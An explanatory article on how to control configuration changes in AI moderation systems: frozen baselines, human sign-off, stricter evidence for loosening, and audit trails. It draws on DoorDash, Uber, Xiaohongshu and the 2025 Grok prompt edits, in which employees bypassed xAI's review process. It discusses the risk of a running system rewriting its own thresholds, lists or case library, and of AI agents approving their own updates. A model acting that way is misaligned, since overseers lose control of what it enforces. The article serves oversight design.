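# Human-approved configuration changes and audit trails in AI moderation systems

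## How an AI moderation system is set up and changed

An AI moderation system is software that checks content against a set of rules and acts on what it finds. Social media companies use them to remove, hide or label posts. Companies that offer AI assistants use them to screen what people ask and what the assistant answers. People write the rules in ordinary language, but the software applies them through settings, such as the score at which it deletes a comment or the list of words it blocks. Changing one setting can alter the outcome for thousands of posts a day while the published rules stay the same. One way to control such changes is to prevent the running system from changing its own settings, have a person approve each change, log every change, and require more evidence to relax a rule than to tighten it.

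Machines already make most content moderation decisions, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta announced a phased move to more advanced AI enforcement in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in 2020 that automated moderation had to be temporary. Two of its writers, York and McSherry, no longer expect it to be temporary in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).

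### The path of one comment

The food delivery company DoorDash runs a moderation system that is simple enough to follow. Its customers, couriers and restaurants exchange more than four million chat messages a day, and the company wants to check each one before it arrives. DoorDash engineer Pereira described the steps in *SafeChat*, a 2026 talk.

When a DoorDash customer messages a courier, the software first filters out empty messages and common pleasantries, and sends images down a separate route. The remaining messages go to a classifier, a small machine-learning model that scores how unsafe each one is from 0 to 1. DoorDash has set the threshold at 0.5. Messages at or below it go through, and those above it go to a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, which gives separate scores for how threatening, profane or sexual the message is. The classifier runs first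 to limit cost and delay. An LLM call takes two to ten seconds on average, while the classifier usually takes less than a tenth of a second, and fewer than 10% of messages need the LLM.

The system then uses the LLM's scores to choose an action. It masks swear words and delivers the message, but blocks insults and threats. It also offers anyone who is threatened a free cancellation, and in the worst cases it cancels the order itself and warns the sender. Pereira advised engineers to ask an LLM for a score, never a yes or no, because a team can later adjust the threshold without changing the model.

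Social platforms can also send the post to a human reviewer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes one way to choose which posts to send. A second model estimates the probability that the LLM's verdict is correct. If the estimate reaches a set threshold, the system uses the verdict; otherwise a person reviews the post. The threshold depends on the cost of an uncaught error and the cost of a reviewer's time. If an error costs $10, a review costs 50 cents, and the reviewer always catches the error, reviewing a verdict saves money on average when the verdict has less than a 95% chance of being right.

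The user may appeal the decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys how LLMs can help with appeals, for instance by summarizing long threads for the reviewer or drafting an explanation of which rule the post broke. Complaints also show the company what its system missed. DoorDash learned from its support agents that abuse written in abbreviations was getting through. The small classifier had scored it as safe, so the LLM, which might have recognized it, never received it.

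Filters on AI models apply the same steps twice, once to the user's request and once to the model's answer. OpenAI's free moderation service scores both in 13 categories, and its guide, *Moderation*, advises customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter Uber built for its customer-facing assistants, in which an LLM reads each message and returns a single word, allow or block. The filter has no score and therefore no threshold, so the company adjusts it by editing two written lists, an allowlist of the kinds of request an assistant may handle and a blocklist of the kinds it must refuse.

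### What counts as configuration, and who changes it

The configuration is everything that fixes how a moderation system decides and that someone can change without rebuilding it.

| Part of the configuration | Example | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | DoorDash's 0.5 for a second look | Product or policy staff, with help from machine-learning engineers |
| Rules | Mask a swear word, block an insult | Product or policy staff |
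| Prompts | The instructions and policy text that an LLM receives | Product or policy staff, or engineers |
| Lists | Uber's allowlists and blocklists | The team behind each assistant; central staff for attacks common to all |
| Model version | The ninth version of DoorDash's small classifier | Machine-learning engineers, or an outside vendor |

Policy staff used to need engineers to change most of these settings. At DoorDash, teams now choose models, write prompts and set conditions through a no-code interface. When complaints showed that much of what upset people was disrespect rather than danger, the company added disrespect to the categories it asks the LLM about.

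Changing a prompt's wording can affect moderation as much as changing the model. Pal and colleagues tested one classifier on about 2,000 labelled messages and varied only the prompt. The classifier caught 75% of the messages it should have blocked when given a general description of the assistant, and 95% when given an allowlist that the team had revised once after studying its errors. It wrongly blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages in both cases. With only a blocklist, it caught 51%. Kath and colleagues cite research in which the same model rated the same sentence harmful under one prompt and neutral under another. Prompt edits should therefore be controlled in the same way as threshold changes, even when they look like minor wording changes.

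Some changes start outside the company that uses the moderation system. OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that customers' policies based on its scores may need recalibration, so a customer's filter can change even if the customer changes nothing. Perspective API, which many publishers and platforms have used to score comments for toxicity, will close on December 31, 2026, with no direct help to migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Each of them needs a new model and new thresholds, because a score of 0.8 may mean different things in different models.

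AI tools have recently begun to propose changes too. At Uber, a separate program groups the filter's past errors and drafts edits to the lists. It can write only to a new draft, not to the live policy, and it cannot relabel the errors or approve its own proposal. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers AI agents that write their own updates. In its scheme, a proposed update must pass statistical tests and then a trial on limited traffic. The agent may not alter the update during the trial, because it would then no longer be the version that passed the tests.

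### Two kinds of error, and an example

A moderation system can make two kinds of error. A false removal is action against content that breaks no rule. For example, the Oversight Board describes an Instagram post in Portuguese that showed the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's rules allow nudity for that purpose, but a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. A missed violation is rule-breaking content that the system does not act on. For example, Meta's automated systems did not catch a Facebook post in Polish that used coded language about curtains to urge transgender people to kill themselves.

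Two percentages measure these errors. Precision is the share of removed items that broke a rule, so false removals lower it. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system removed, so missed violations lower it.

A hypothetical platform illustrates the trade-off between the two. It receives 1,000,000 comments a day, of which 10,000 break its harassment rule. A classifier scores every comment, and the system removes any that score at or above the threshold.

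| Per day (invented figures) | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Harmless comments removed (false removals) | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Violations left up (missed violations) | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Precision | 70% | 85% |
| Recall | 70% | 55% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the system removes 10,000 comments a day. Of these, 7,000 are violations, out of 10,000 violations in total, so 70% of removals are correct and 70% of violations are removed. Raising the threshold to 0.90 leaves up 2,000 more harmless comments a day and 1,500 more violations. Total errors fall from 6,000 to 5,500, but the change is worth making only if a missed violation does less than one and a third times the harm of a false removal (2,000 divided by 1,500). People can disagree about how the two harms compare, and the classifier doesn't measure either one. The platform could also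 send the 3,500 comments that score between the two thresholds to human reviewers, if it can afford the reviewers.

Raising a removal threshold is a loosening, even though a higher threshold sounds stricter. Fewer comments reach the new threshold, so the system acts against only part of what it acted against before. Lowering the threshold is a tightening. In the scheme for trusting an LLM's verdict, however, a higher threshold sends more cases to people, so whoever approves a change from 0.80 to 0.90 has to know what the number controls.

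Precision also depends on how common violations are. In Uber's test, about half the messages deserved blocking, and the revised allowlist reached a precision of 96%. On the invented platform, a filter with the same error rates as in that test would remove about 9,500 violations a day along with some 35,600 harmless comments, a precision of 21%. Only one comment in a hundred breaks the rule on that platform, so wrong removals outnumber correct ones even though the error rate on harmless comments is small. (Pal and colleagues report that in live use Uber's filter wrongly blocks under 1% of legitimate messages.) A precision figure from a test set is weak evidence about live traffic unless the mix of content is similar.

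Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the violations that the system missed. To estimate it, a platform has to label a sample of everything people post. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a platform that uses an LLM for the labelling and publishes a figure for a policy only once the LLM and its prompt agree closely enough with human labels. The measuring tool therefore has its own configuration, and changing it can change the measured recall even when the moderation system stays the same.

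### The control in outline

The running system works from an approved version of the configuration, called the frozen baseline, which it can read but not alter. Every change to that baseline needs sign-off, meaning recorded approval from a named person who did not propose the change. Loosening the configuration requires more evidence than tightening it. An audit trail records who changed what, when, why and on what evidence, and links each version to the decisions made under it.

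Most of this comes from configuration management, the long-standing software practice of identifying versions and controlling changes to them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for the practice: engineers can trace a result to a specific configuration, and they can return to a known version when a change fails. Security standards turned the practice into requirements. The best-known list is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, reprints these controls by family. Its *Configuration Management (CM)* family requires organizations to keep a current baseline, retain earlier versions for rollback, approve or reject each proposed change and restrict who can make one. Many organizations assign approval to a standing committee,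 which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* calls a Configuration Control Board or Change Advisory Board. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* family covers what each log record must contain and how to protect it from tampering.

A second precedent for the frozen baseline comes from US medical device regulation. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a "locked" algorithm as one that always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning from patient data during use. The AI devices the agency had cleared by then were typically locked, and later changes to the algorithm would probably need a new review. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control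 Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can now use its original application to describe planned modifications and how it will test them, then make those modifications without applying again.

The higher bar for loosening settings has a less clear precedent. The closest is NIST control CM-6, under which organizations choose the most restrictive settings that still let a system do its work, and document and approve any exceptions. In computer security, an overly restrictive setting mostly causes inconvenience. On a platform, it removes harmless speech, so the reasoning only partly applies.

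Uber's filter comes close to the whole pattern. Staff never edit a live policy in place, an independent person reviews every activation, and the log of each decision includes the policy version. But Pal and colleagues describe one set of acceptance thresholds for all changes, with no stricter thresholds for changes that loosen a policy, and their experiments compare versions of the filter, not ways of approving changes to it. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of the four parts together, so the evidence for each part comes from the field where it originated.

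## The frozen baseline: what stays fixed while the system runs

People can replace the frozen baseline at any time by approving a new version, but the software that makes the decisions cannot change it. For example, the software cannot lower its own threshold, add words to its own blocklist or rewrite its own prompt.

A frozen baseline changes only when a person approves the change. A platform could approve a new baseline every morning, as long as nothing changed between approvals. Version numbers alone don't freeze a baseline. A program that edits its blocklist every night and saves each edit under a new number keeps a complete history, but nobody approved the edits. Fixing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, isn't enough either, because the same model can decide differently under a new prompt or threshold. The FDA's idea of a locked algorithm, one that always gives the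 same result for the same input, is closer to the aim.

### What has to be pinned

Pinning a component means naming one exact version of it and running only that version. A platform that wants to reproduce last month's decisions has to pin everything that could have affected them.

| Component | What to pin | How it can move otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model run in-house | A hash of the weight file (a fingerprint that changes if any byte does) | Serving software converts or replaces the file |
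| Model run by a provider | A dated snapshot, and the company hosting it | The provider points the same name at a newer model |
| Prompt | The full text, with its punctuation and layout | Someone tidies the wording |
| Thresholds and rules | Each value and what it controls | A script adjusts them to meet a target |
| Lists | A complete copy | A nightly import adds or removes entries |
| Retrieval data | A copy of the documents or past cases that the system looks up | New cases arrive |

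Models that a provider hosts are the hardest to pin. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) contrasts gpt-4o, an alias that can point to a newer model next month, with gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot that should stay the same. The provider can change the weights, its own prompts and its safety filters behind an alias without notice. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

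That history comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which examines what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer dated or versioned names, five document a name that customers can pin, and two publish a list of the model each alias currently points to. None lets outsiders verify that the model answering them is the one in the published safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. Elsewhere, a customer who pins a snapshot relies on the provider's word.

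Some things can still change after a snapshot is pinned. Two hosts can run the same weights at different numerical precision, and Azure by default adds a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, and anyone who had pinned it there needed a new baseline by then. LLM output also varies by chance, so pinning fixes how likely each verdict is but not always the verdict itself. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an LLM may judge the same post differently on two runs with an identical prompt.

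### Why the prompt belongs in the baseline

When an LLM applies a written policy, an edit to the policy can change its decisions even if the meaning stays the same. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested this at Spotify on requests users had typed to generate playlists. Moderators had labelled 2,115 of them, and the study used six of the labels, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests under several rewrites of the same policy, with five runs for each. Accuracy was highest with a version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with a wordy version. Putting the policy in a data format such as XML or JSON instead of plain text also changed accuracy.

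Two of the rewrites, one with altered punctuation and the other with shorter phrasing, had accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, a difference well within chance. Yet they gave different answers to some of the same requests, which someone who compared only their accuracies would miss and so approve swapping one for the other as harmless. If their errors never overlapped, two prompts that are each wrong about 21% of the time could disagree on as many as 42% of requests.

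*RADE* (2026), a framework for how LLM systems route requests, use memory and escalate cases, proposes measuring the share of requests whose outcome changes between one version and the next, which would expose the difference. This measure adds up errors in opposite directions, which would cancel out in an accuracy figure. On the invented platform with a million comments a day, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 changes the outcome for 3,500 comments, or 0.35%. A changed outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, since the new version may be right, but the measure gives the reviewer a list of posts to read.

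Other evidence suggests that current models are fairly steady. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the same policy at increasing levels of detail and ran them on a random sample of posts. One model gave the same verdict at every level on 95% of posts, and the other did so on 96%. This is reassuring for typical posts, but a random sample includes many easy ones. If 4% of verdicts changed on the invented platform, 40,000 comments a day would be affected, four times the number that break the rule.

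A platform that freezes its own prompt fixes only part of what the model reads. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the platform's. The platform usually can't see the developer's instructions or keep them fixed. The paper argues, without an experiment of its own, that a prompt alone cannot guarantee how a system behaves. It recommends sensitivity analyses, which test how much decisions change when the prompt changes.

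The model matters at least as much as the prompt. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave a set of mostly small models the same test items and instructions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. A model derived from it, with further training to reason before answering, flagged 17% of the harmless items and missed 21% of the harmful ones. A prompt's test results therefore hold only for the model that produced them, and an approver should sign off on the prompt and model together.

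Palla and colleagues argue that formal paperwork for every small edit, even to a comma, would be a burden, but that undocumented edits make it impossible to trace how enforcement changed. A platform can address both problems by having software automatically give every edit a new version number and basing the amount of human review on how many outcomes the edit changes.

### How a baseline moves without anyone approving it

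Change control starts when someone inside the organization proposes a change. No one inside the organization proposes a provider's release, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out, so it never goes through an ordinary approval process.

Updating a model can change its scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of hosted models that grade essays. In all five comparisons, the newer version graded more harshly or more leniently than the older one. The changes had no common direction. Agreement in scoring rose with one update of Anthropic's Sonnet model and fell with the next. Although essay grading is a different task from moderation, a moderation classifier also turns text into a score. If a new version scores everything slightly higher, a threshold of 0.80 removes more posts than before, even though nobody approved stricter moderation.

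*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a gate that tests each model update and blocks any that fail until someone reviews them. The gate works only if the platform can stay on the old version during the review. For updates that arrive unannounced, a platform can send the same test posts every hour and watch for changed answers. The essay study did something similar and detected within hours that a provider had restricted access to an older model. *Recursive Governance* goes further and suspends an AI agent as soon as its model changes, until it passes validation again. A busy platform can't suspend its filter without either holding every post or letting every post through, so it needs an earlier approved version to fall back on.

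A model can change unexpectedly even when it runs in-house. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, describe Tantular Cyber, a tool that scans code for security flaws and uses an LLM on the user's own machine to explain them. While they were comparing models, Ollama, the program that serves them, automatically migrated two models to new weight files the first time it loaded them. The first requests ran on the old files and the rest ran on the new ones. For one of the models, the new file was identical to Tantular's own, so the test was partly comparing a model with itself. The test software had recorded the files' hashes only at the start, so its report listed files that were used for only part of the test.

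Ghifiardi and Rachman now plan to record the hash with every response and to exclude any result whose hash is missing or has changed. A live platform can't discard its decisions in the same way, but it could use the hashes to find which ones to check again.

*Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (January 2026), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a possible case in a commercial filter. A user at LG Electronics wrote that Azure's filter had become less strict although the company had not changed its settings. The user gave two examples in Korean, one of them a request for news about the situation in Yemen. According to the user, the filter had previously blocked both as high-severity violence but now rated them low and let them through. A Microsoft moderator replied a week later with filter settings that blocked the messages, and the user accepted the answer.

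The reply neither confirmed nor ruled out a change on Microsoft's side, so this remains one customer's account. If there was a change, it may have been an improvement, since both messages look like harmless requests for news. But the user had also asked for a history of changes to the filter, and the reply didn't mention one. Without one, customers can't tell a vendor's update from a mistake in their own settings.

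### Fixed rules and adjustable values

Some settings need regular adjustment, and an approval process that treats them all alike will be too slow for some or too weak for others. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to divide them. The software checks an AI assistant's proposed actions in a hospital, such as sending a patient's referral to a nursing facility, before they happen. Each of its settings belongs to one of two classes.

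Invariants hold everywhere. For example, every action that changes something must pass the checks, the system must record every verdict, and an unresolved doubt can never lead to approval. Changing an invariant requires approval from the institution's governance body. Tunable values, such as the confidence a model needs before the system relies on its reading of a record, may vary between hospital units, but only within a declared range. Changing a tunable value requires approval from a safety and operations board. The registry that stores the settings rejects any version that omits an invariant or puts a value outside its range, so a board can't approve such a version by accident.

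"Tunable" here means that people may change the value. On its own, the running system can only reduce its autonomy and hand work back to staff when its measurements deteriorate. A moderation platform could copy the scheme by making the right to appeal an invariant and letting the policy team set the harassment threshold between 0.75 and 0.85.

ClinGuard is a proof of concept that has not run in live care. In tests on two sets of patient records, one of them synthetic, it caught 91% and 87% of the faults its designers planted. Those faults were bad proposals from the assistant, such as citing a policy that doesn't exist. None were unapproved changes to settings, so the tests are evidence for ClinGuard's checks but not for its control of configuration.

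### Designs in which the policy moves

Some designers reject a fixed policy. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes an open-source filter for LLM applications in which each request carries its own policy, which consists of the categories to check and a threshold. The filter's model begins its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe". The software converts the model's raw scores for those two words into a probability of "unsafe", and flags the content if that probability reaches the request's threshold.

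Wang and Li argue that one filter has to serve customers with different needs. A bank may care most about leaked data and fraudulent advice, while a creative-writing site may want to switch off the political filter. If each request carries its own policy, neither customer has to retrain or restart the model. This is a good argument against a single policy for everyone, but each customer can still have a frozen baseline. The customer can store its approved policy in a gateway, a program that sits between its application and the filter and attaches the policy to every request. Without a gateway, anybody who can edit the application's code can loosen the policy for a single request, and the filter's own settings won't show the change.

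The labels can also mislead an approver. Wang and Li describe high sensitivity as acting on weaker signals, but in their example settings "high" means a threshold of 0.7, where the filter acts on the least content. A request for approval should therefore give the threshold and say whether the filter will act on more or less content, instead of giving the label.

Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*, let the running system adapt its decisions to conditions on the platform. They borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, which measures a system's state and corrects it repeatedly. The simplest of their adaptive strategies moves the removal threshold by a formula:

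threshold = 0.7 − 0.2 × (measured harm − target harm) / target harm

The result cannot go below 0 or above 1. When harm is on target, the threshold is 0.7. If harm rises to 50% above the target, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the system removes more. If harm falls to half the target, the threshold rises to 0.8.

Tessa and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100 time steps, once in calm conditions and once with a temporary surge of harmful posts. They scored each strategy by how far it left the platform from its targets for harm, user activity and engagement, plus a penalty for actions out of proportion to the post, so lower scores are better.

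| Strategy | Calm | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 0.621 | 1.565 |
| Removal at a fixed threshold of 0.7 | 0.677 | 1.298 |
| Removal at the moving threshold | 0.625 | 1.310 |
| A fixed action for each level of severity | 0.315 | 1.241 |
| Controller that predicts the effects of each action (MPC) | 0.080 | 0.912 |
| Controller that also reacts to past deviations (PID) | 0.065 | 0.661 |

The moving threshold beat the fixed one by about 8% in calm conditions and was 1% worse in the surge. The large gains came from the two controllers, which choose among doing nothing, warnings, demotions, removals and bans. A platform can instead freeze a table that matches each level of severity to an action. Such a table achieved 59% of the best controller's improvement over the fixed threshold in calm conditions but only 9% in the surge, so the case for letting the system adapt is strongest when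 conditions change quickly. However, the simulation favours the controllers because they know in advance how users tend to respond to each action, which a real platform would have to estimate.

### Hard cases

Suppose an approver signs off on the formula above. The formula never changes, but the threshold does, and the threshold is part of the configuration. On a strict reading, the platform no longer has a frozen baseline. The system might remove a post on Monday and leave up an identical one on Tuesday, with no approval in between.

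ClinGuard's ranges suggest a compromise. The approver could sign off on the formula together with a range of thresholds, say 0.65 to 0.75. Every value in that range would count as approved, much as the FDA lets manufacturers describe planned modifications in advance. Testing both ends of the range would then show the most and the least that the system can remove. Posts that score 0.75 or more always come down, posts below 0.65 always stay up, and the rest depend on that day's threshold. The simulated range of 0 to 1 offers no such assurance, because the threshold falls to zero once measured harm reaches four and a half times the target, and the system then removes every post.

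The approver also has to check the formula's inputs. In the simulation, measured harm is the sum of all posts' harm scores. If posting doubled on an election night and the average post stayed as harmful as the target allows, the threshold would fall to 0.5 only because there were more posts. The two controllers are harder to approve in advance because they choose among several actions, and no pair of extreme settings bounds what they can do.

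A second difficulty is that a system's decisions can change as its memory grows, even if its model stays fixed. Lu and colleagues built such a system, CaseLaw, at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It summarizes each new post and finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case that is similar enough votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is similar enough, a person decides. The models, the prompt and the voting rule stay frozen. When the policy changes, staff relabel cases, add new ones or adjust how similar a case must be to vote. In the test data, a policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of 50,000 posts, and CaseLaw adapted without retraining.

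Changes to the library can completely change the policy, even when everything engineers usually think of as the model is fixed. The library is therefore part of the configuration, and a frozen baseline has to include a copy of it. If staff review new cases and release them as a new version of the library, the baseline remains intact. If the system files its own verdicts as new cases, it is rewriting its own policy, and an early mistake can make similar mistakes more likely. Still, a single new case carries less risk than a prompt edit, because it affects only posts that resemble it, while a prompt edit can affect every post.

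Language can also change while the configuration stays the same. A word that was an insult when staff approved the list may since have become a friendly greeting, or the reverse. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audited how models judge reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for its own use. The models agreed poorly with human judgments about when such a word was acceptable, and adding definitions to the prompt improved some verdicts and worsened others. The audit studied differences in context rather than change over time, but a word whose meaning depends on the speaker can also change meaning as different people start using it.

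The baseline in this case still counts as frozen because the configuration hasn't changed, but its error rates may have changed a good deal. Pinning can make this worse, because a provider's newer model may have been trained on current slang that the pinned one has not seen. An unpinned alias would pick up the new meaning, along with every other change the provider made. A platform that pins its model has to measure errors on fresh posts and submit a new version for approval when the error rate rises.

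## Human approval: the steps from proposal to live change

A new version replaces the frozen baseline only after sign-off, the recorded approval of a named person who did not propose the change. For example, an analyst might propose raising the removal threshold from 0.80 to 0.90, and the head of policy might approve it. The record includes both names and the exact version approved.

When the head of policy signs off on a threshold change, that decision determines what happens to 3,500 comments a day, few of which anyone will read, whereas a moderator who reviews a borderline comment decides only that case. Moderators can judge every comment they receive correctly and still not notice that the threshold has moved, because they may never see the comments that the system stops removing.

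Human approval also differs from oversight after the fact, such as an audit or a ruling by the Oversight Board. Auditors can find a bad change and have it reversed, but by then it has affected people.

### One change, step by step

| Step | The change from 0.80 to 0.90 | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The analyst writes down both values, what the number controls and the predicted effect: 3,500 fewer removals a day, 2,000 of them harmless comments and 1,500 violations | The analyst cannot predict an effect |
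| Stored cases | The team applies both thresholds to past comments that people have labelled | The results contradict the prediction |
| Shadow mode | The system enforces 0.80 and records what 0.90 would have done | Far more or far fewer than 3,500 outcomes a day change |
| Review | The head of policy reads the results and a sample of the affected comments | The head of policy rejects the change or asks for more tests |
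| Activation | The threshold of 0.90 applies to 5% of comments, then to all | The live version differs from the approved one |
| Monitoring | Staff compare the live results with the prediction | More violations stay up than the analyst predicted |

If monitoring turns up a problem, the platform rolls back to the version with 0.80.

The prediction has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. "This will reduce false removals" is true of almost any higher threshold, so nobody can check it later. If the prediction is 2,000 harmless comments and 1,500 violations, the reviewer can dispute those figures, and the people who monitor the change can compare them with the results.

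The team should draw the stored cases from comments that score between the old and new thresholds, because only those comments have a different outcome. A random sample of 1,000 comments would contain only three or four of them, so the two settings would look almost identical in the test, whatever the change does.

Testing a threshold change in shadow mode takes little extra computation, because the classifier has already scored each comment. Testing a new prompt requires calling the LLM a second time. The platform learns how many outcomes change, but people still have to label a sample to find out which changes are improvements. The platform also can't use shadow mode to predict how users will react. If harassers post more once the system removes less, the platform will see that only after activation.

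At the 5% stage, about 175 outcomes a day should change, with about 75 more violations staying up. Appeals are a poor signal because the system removes fewer comments, so appeals will fall whether the change is good or bad. User reports and a fresh labelled sample from the band are more informative.

Rolling back the setting doesn't undo the decisions made under it. If the platform runs at 0.90 for ten days before rolling back, about 15,000 extra violations are still up. Staff have to find the comments that scored between 0.80 and 0.90 in those ten days and run them through the old version. If the failed change had tightened the setting instead, staff would have to restore harmless comments, whose authors may have left the platform by then.

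### Snapshots, clones and test sets at Uber

The written lists in Uber's filter go through nearly the same steps. According to Pal and colleagues, the company keeps the lists that staff edit separate from the lists that the filter enforces. When a team applies its lists to a filter, the software copies all four into a snapshot: allow and block lists for users' requests, and allow and block lists for the assistant's answers. Later edits to the originals don't change the snapshot. To change a policy, staff clone it and edit the clone, so the live policy keeps running unchanged while they work.

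The new version then has to meet preset standards on each of three sets of messages. A "golden" set holds clear-cut cases that any acceptable version should get right. An adversarial set holds attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a production set comes from live traffic. A version that catches more attacks but blocks ordinary customers should fail on the production set, even though its average score across all the messages might look acceptable.

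Uber keeps the errors that prompted an edit out of the tests. Otherwise an engineer could write one line for each known error and score perfectly on those errors without improving the filter in general. Uber also keeps near-duplicates and variants of one attack together, either all in the examples that engineers learn from or all in the test. It also limits how many examples come from each source so that one persistent user can't dominate the sample.

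An experiment by Pal and colleagues illustrates what a reviewer needs to see. They tested three successive versions of an allowlist, each on messages that had not been used to write it.

| Version | Accuracy | Messages wrongly let through | Legitimate messages wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Second | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Third | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Accuracy rose each time, but the third version wrongly blocked a larger share of legitimate messages than the second. The difference was roughly 13 messages against 9, so it may be chance. The trade-off was clearer in a bigger test, where adding a blocklist to the revised allowlist cut the share of messages wrongly let through from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. A proposer could honestly present that change as a large gain in security, so the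 reviewer should insist on seeing both error rates.

At Uber, once an independent person has approved the new version, the same snapshot runs in shadow mode on a sample of traffic, then enforces its decisions on a limited share, and finally becomes active. Uber distributes the snapshot as data, separately from the software that runs the model, so a team can switch or restore one assistant's policy without changing the others. Because review comes before shadow mode, Uber avoids running weak candidates on live traffic. Reviewing afterwards, as in the example above, lets the reviewer read disagreements from live traffic. A platform with enough staff could review at both points.

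Changes to Uber's shared blocklist of common attacks need a broader review because each new entry takes effect in every assistant. A phrase that signals an attack on a ride-booking assistant may be a normal request to a different one, so whoever approves the entry should see test results from all of them.

Pal and colleagues don't report how many candidates the reviewers reject or how many bad ones they miss. Their account is good evidence that a large company can run such a process, but weak evidence about how much the human review adds to the tests.

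### Approving cases instead of settings

CaseLaw decides each post at Xiaohongshu by the labels of similar past cases, so approving a change mostly means approving cases. Lu and colleagues had 20 senior moderators label the posts in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review, in which the labeller and the checker work without knowledge of each other. The company accepted the batch only if the labeller and the checker agreed on more than 95% of the sample. Otherwise, moderators revised the labels and repeated the review.

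The moderators labelled 50,000 posts. If the rounds were equal in size, each covered 10,000 posts and the checkers saw 1,000 of them. A batch could pass with 49 disagreements, which suggests nearly 500 disputed labels in the whole batch. Agreement also measures consistency, as Lu and colleagues note, so two moderators who misread the policy in the same way will agree.

The system stores new cases from live moderation, with their labels, in a separate log that it doesn't use for decisions. Moderators periodically check a sample, and a batch can join the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels. Most new cases can therefore enter the library without a moderator checking them. This still counts as sign-off if a named person approves the batch, but that person is relying on the sample.

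Checking labels one at a time can miss how a batch affects the whole library. Lu and colleagues kept the library at 40,000 cases and changed only the balance between labels. With equal numbers of each label, the system correctly identified 76.6% of the posts in the category it handled worst. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, that figure was 51.4%. Adding many near-duplicates also reduced performance. A batch could therefore have every label correct, pass the 95% check and still make moderation worse. The approver needs the whole library to be tested on posts outside it, as Uber tests its lists.

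When the policy changes, moderators search for the affected cases and relabel them, and the system keeps versions of the revisions. Lu and colleagues describe no double-blind review or 95% requirement for this step. Relabelling can alter far more decisions than an ordinary batch of new cases, so a platform that copies the design should add an independent check to this step first.

### The Grok prompt edits

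Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X. Its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every conversation, affects what it may say, much as a policy prompt affects what an LLM moderator removes. In 2025, xAI had repeated public trouble with changes to those instructions.

In February, users noticed that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reverted the edit after users pointed it out.

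Babuschkin argued that "the system is working as it should" because xAI let users see the prompts. He had a point, since secret prompts would have made the edit harder to find. But one employee had still been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner, and outsiders caught the edit only after it was live.

The next edit came on May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long answer about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI called the edit unauthorized and restored the earlier prompt. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted in full, xAI admitted that it had a review process for prompt changes and that the edit had "circumvented" it.

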